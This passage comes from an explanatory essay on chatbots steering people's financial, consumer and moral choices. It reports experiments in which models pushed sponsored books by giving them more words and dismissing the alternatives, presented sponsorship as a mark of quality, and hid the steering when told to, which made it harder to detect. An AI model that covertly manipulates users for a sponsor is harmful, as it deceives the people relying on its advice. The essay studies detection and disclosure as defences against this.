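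Greubel and colleagues suggest that firms screen for recommendations that are worse than an available alternative in every respect. In the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), Herweg adds that providers should have to align advice with customers' interests and submit it to monitoring and audits. Screening would work well for index funds, but it would rarely help with the nurse's question, because reporting her colleague and staying silent each have something in their favour.

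### Advertising in chatbots

Companies have a strong commercial reason to let sponsors influence advice, because language models are expensive to run and their use is growing faster than revenue. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (April 2026) that major companies were already experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, although chat advertising had earlier been described within the industry as a "last resort".

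An advertisement next to an answer is fairly easy to ignore. The greater worry is that the model giving the advice will also do the selling. Salvi and colleagues compared the two by asking 2,012 Americans who read ebooks to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". Some people used a search page, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

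The last column combines whether people noticed any steering with how accurately they named the promoted books:

| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| First in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Actively promoted by the chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Actively promoted, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
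| Actively promoted, with instructions to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Listing sponsored books first made little difference, but having the chatbot argue for them nearly tripled the rate in the search group. The warning and labels didn't significantly reduce this effect. When the researchers told the models to hide what they were doing, the models persuaded fewer people but were harder to detect.

The chatbots did much of their persuading by making the other books sound dull. They added caveats to those books or described them in a flat line or two, while giving sponsored books about 67 more words. These two practices were the strongest predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book. In the labelled version, the chatbots sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

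People who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page, even when the chatbot was promoting books. Participants could swap their book for a dollar. After they learned about the promotion, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each group where the chatbot had argued for sponsored books. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the sponsorship labels all along. They seem to have known that some books were sponsored without realising that the chatbot's praise for them was part of the promotion.

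The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were presumably as good as the rest, and choosing one wasn't necessarily a mistake. The stakes would be higher if someone asked a chatbot whether they owed it to their father to care for him at home, and a company that runs care homes had paid to influence the answer. The chatbot could write three warm paragraphs about professional care and one brief, flat sentence about home care without saying anything false.

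### Naming a tactic and naming an interest

DISARM greatly reduced a chatbot's influence, but disclosing the bank's interest and labelling sponsored books did not. One likely reason is that a label on a tactic points to particular words. The nurse can ignore "someone as thoughtful as you" and see what remains of the argument. If she knows only that the hospital has an interest in her decision, every sentence looks as convincing as it did before. Salvi and colleagues explain their result similarly, suggesting that the labels identified products but didn't help people recognise the chatbot's arguments as persuasion.

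The disclosure in the investment experiment was also vague. Investors didn't know which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so they couldn't tell which way to correct for the advice. Warnings that specified a chatbot's partisan lean cut its influence by up to 28%. But vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because the "Sponsored" labels showed exactly which books the chatbot was promoting.

The questions also differed. Smith and colleagues asked about subjects such as overwork and whether companies can be trusted with personal data. Most people have some view on these to return to if they stop trusting the adviser. Someone who can't work out which fund is cheaper has less to return to. But this doesn't explain the investors who made larger payments, because most of them would have chosen correctly if they had ignored the chatbot.

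DISARM named both the chatbot's possible aims and its tactics, so it didn't test either one alone. A fairer comparison would keep the adviser and the question the same, and show some people only the tactic, some only the aim and its direction, some both and some neither.

Naming the interest could still be more useful for moral advice. A label can highlight flattery but not a consideration the chatbot has left out, and the book experiment suggests that neglecting the alternatives is one of the more effective ways to steer people. If the nurse knows that the hospital would rather she didn't contact the regulator, she can look for reasons to contact it that the chatbot left out.

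### Suspecting manipulation where there is none

Researchers know much less about false alarms than about manipulation that goes unnoticed. Polls can't show how many of the people who feel manipulated are mistaken. The DISARM experiment can't measure false alarms either, because every chatbot in it was manipulative, so a participant who had become suspicious of everything would have looked like a success.

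Judging by the detection scores, about 12% of the search group in the book experiment thought the system was steering them. It was, but only by listing sponsored books first. When they named the books they thought it had favoured, they were right 24% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing, so their suspicion seems to have had little to do with what they had seen. By contrast, people who noticed a chatbot actively promoting books were right about 80% of the time.

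Shen and colleagues' design is better suited to measuring false alarms, since a third of their participants talked to an assistant with no hidden aim and everyone rated how manipulative the assistant was. A study of labels would need a similar group, in which some people see mistaken tags on honest advice. When Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people while developing DISARM, none rejected a tag outright. Those tags matched the chatbot's plan, but people who accept tags so readily might also accept wrong ones.

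Many of a detector's warnings would probably be false. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 conversations involve a hidden aim, and a detector catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the honest ones. It would flag 40 conversations with a hidden aim and 95 honest ones, so about 70% of its warnings would be false. This hypothetical detector is far better than the one Smith and colleagues tried.

Moral advice is especially likely to set off false alarms, because good moral reasons often resemble manipulative tactics. Shen and colleagues' list of tactics includes fear, guilt, empathy and appeals to authority. If a chatbot tells the nurse that skipped checks will eventually hurt a patient, and asks her to imagine explaining that to the family, a detector could easily label this as an appeal to fear and guilt. But the danger is real, and the family's grief is a reason to act. A nurse who learned to discount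 every emotional appeal would reason worse about her problem.

People may also be most suspicious of the wrong advisers. In the donation experiment described earlier, the less an adviser agreed with participants, the more manipulative they thought it was. An honest chatbot that tells the nurse something unwelcome is therefore more likely to be wrongly thought manipulative than one that flatters her.

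Disclosing an interest doesn't always make people distrust good advice, however. When the bank's chatbot promoted the better fund, 90% of investors chose it even though they knew about the bonus. But the disclosure didn't deter them from following bad advice, and a warning strong enough to do so might also have led them to reject some good advice.

A nurse who suspects the hospital's chatbot of manipulating her can put the same question to a chatbot that the hospital doesn't run, or to a colleague on another ward. If the second answer includes the same considerations, her suspicion is no longer a good reason to dismiss them. If it mentions the regulator and the hospital's chatbot never did, she has found a specific omission, which is more useful than the suspicion alone.
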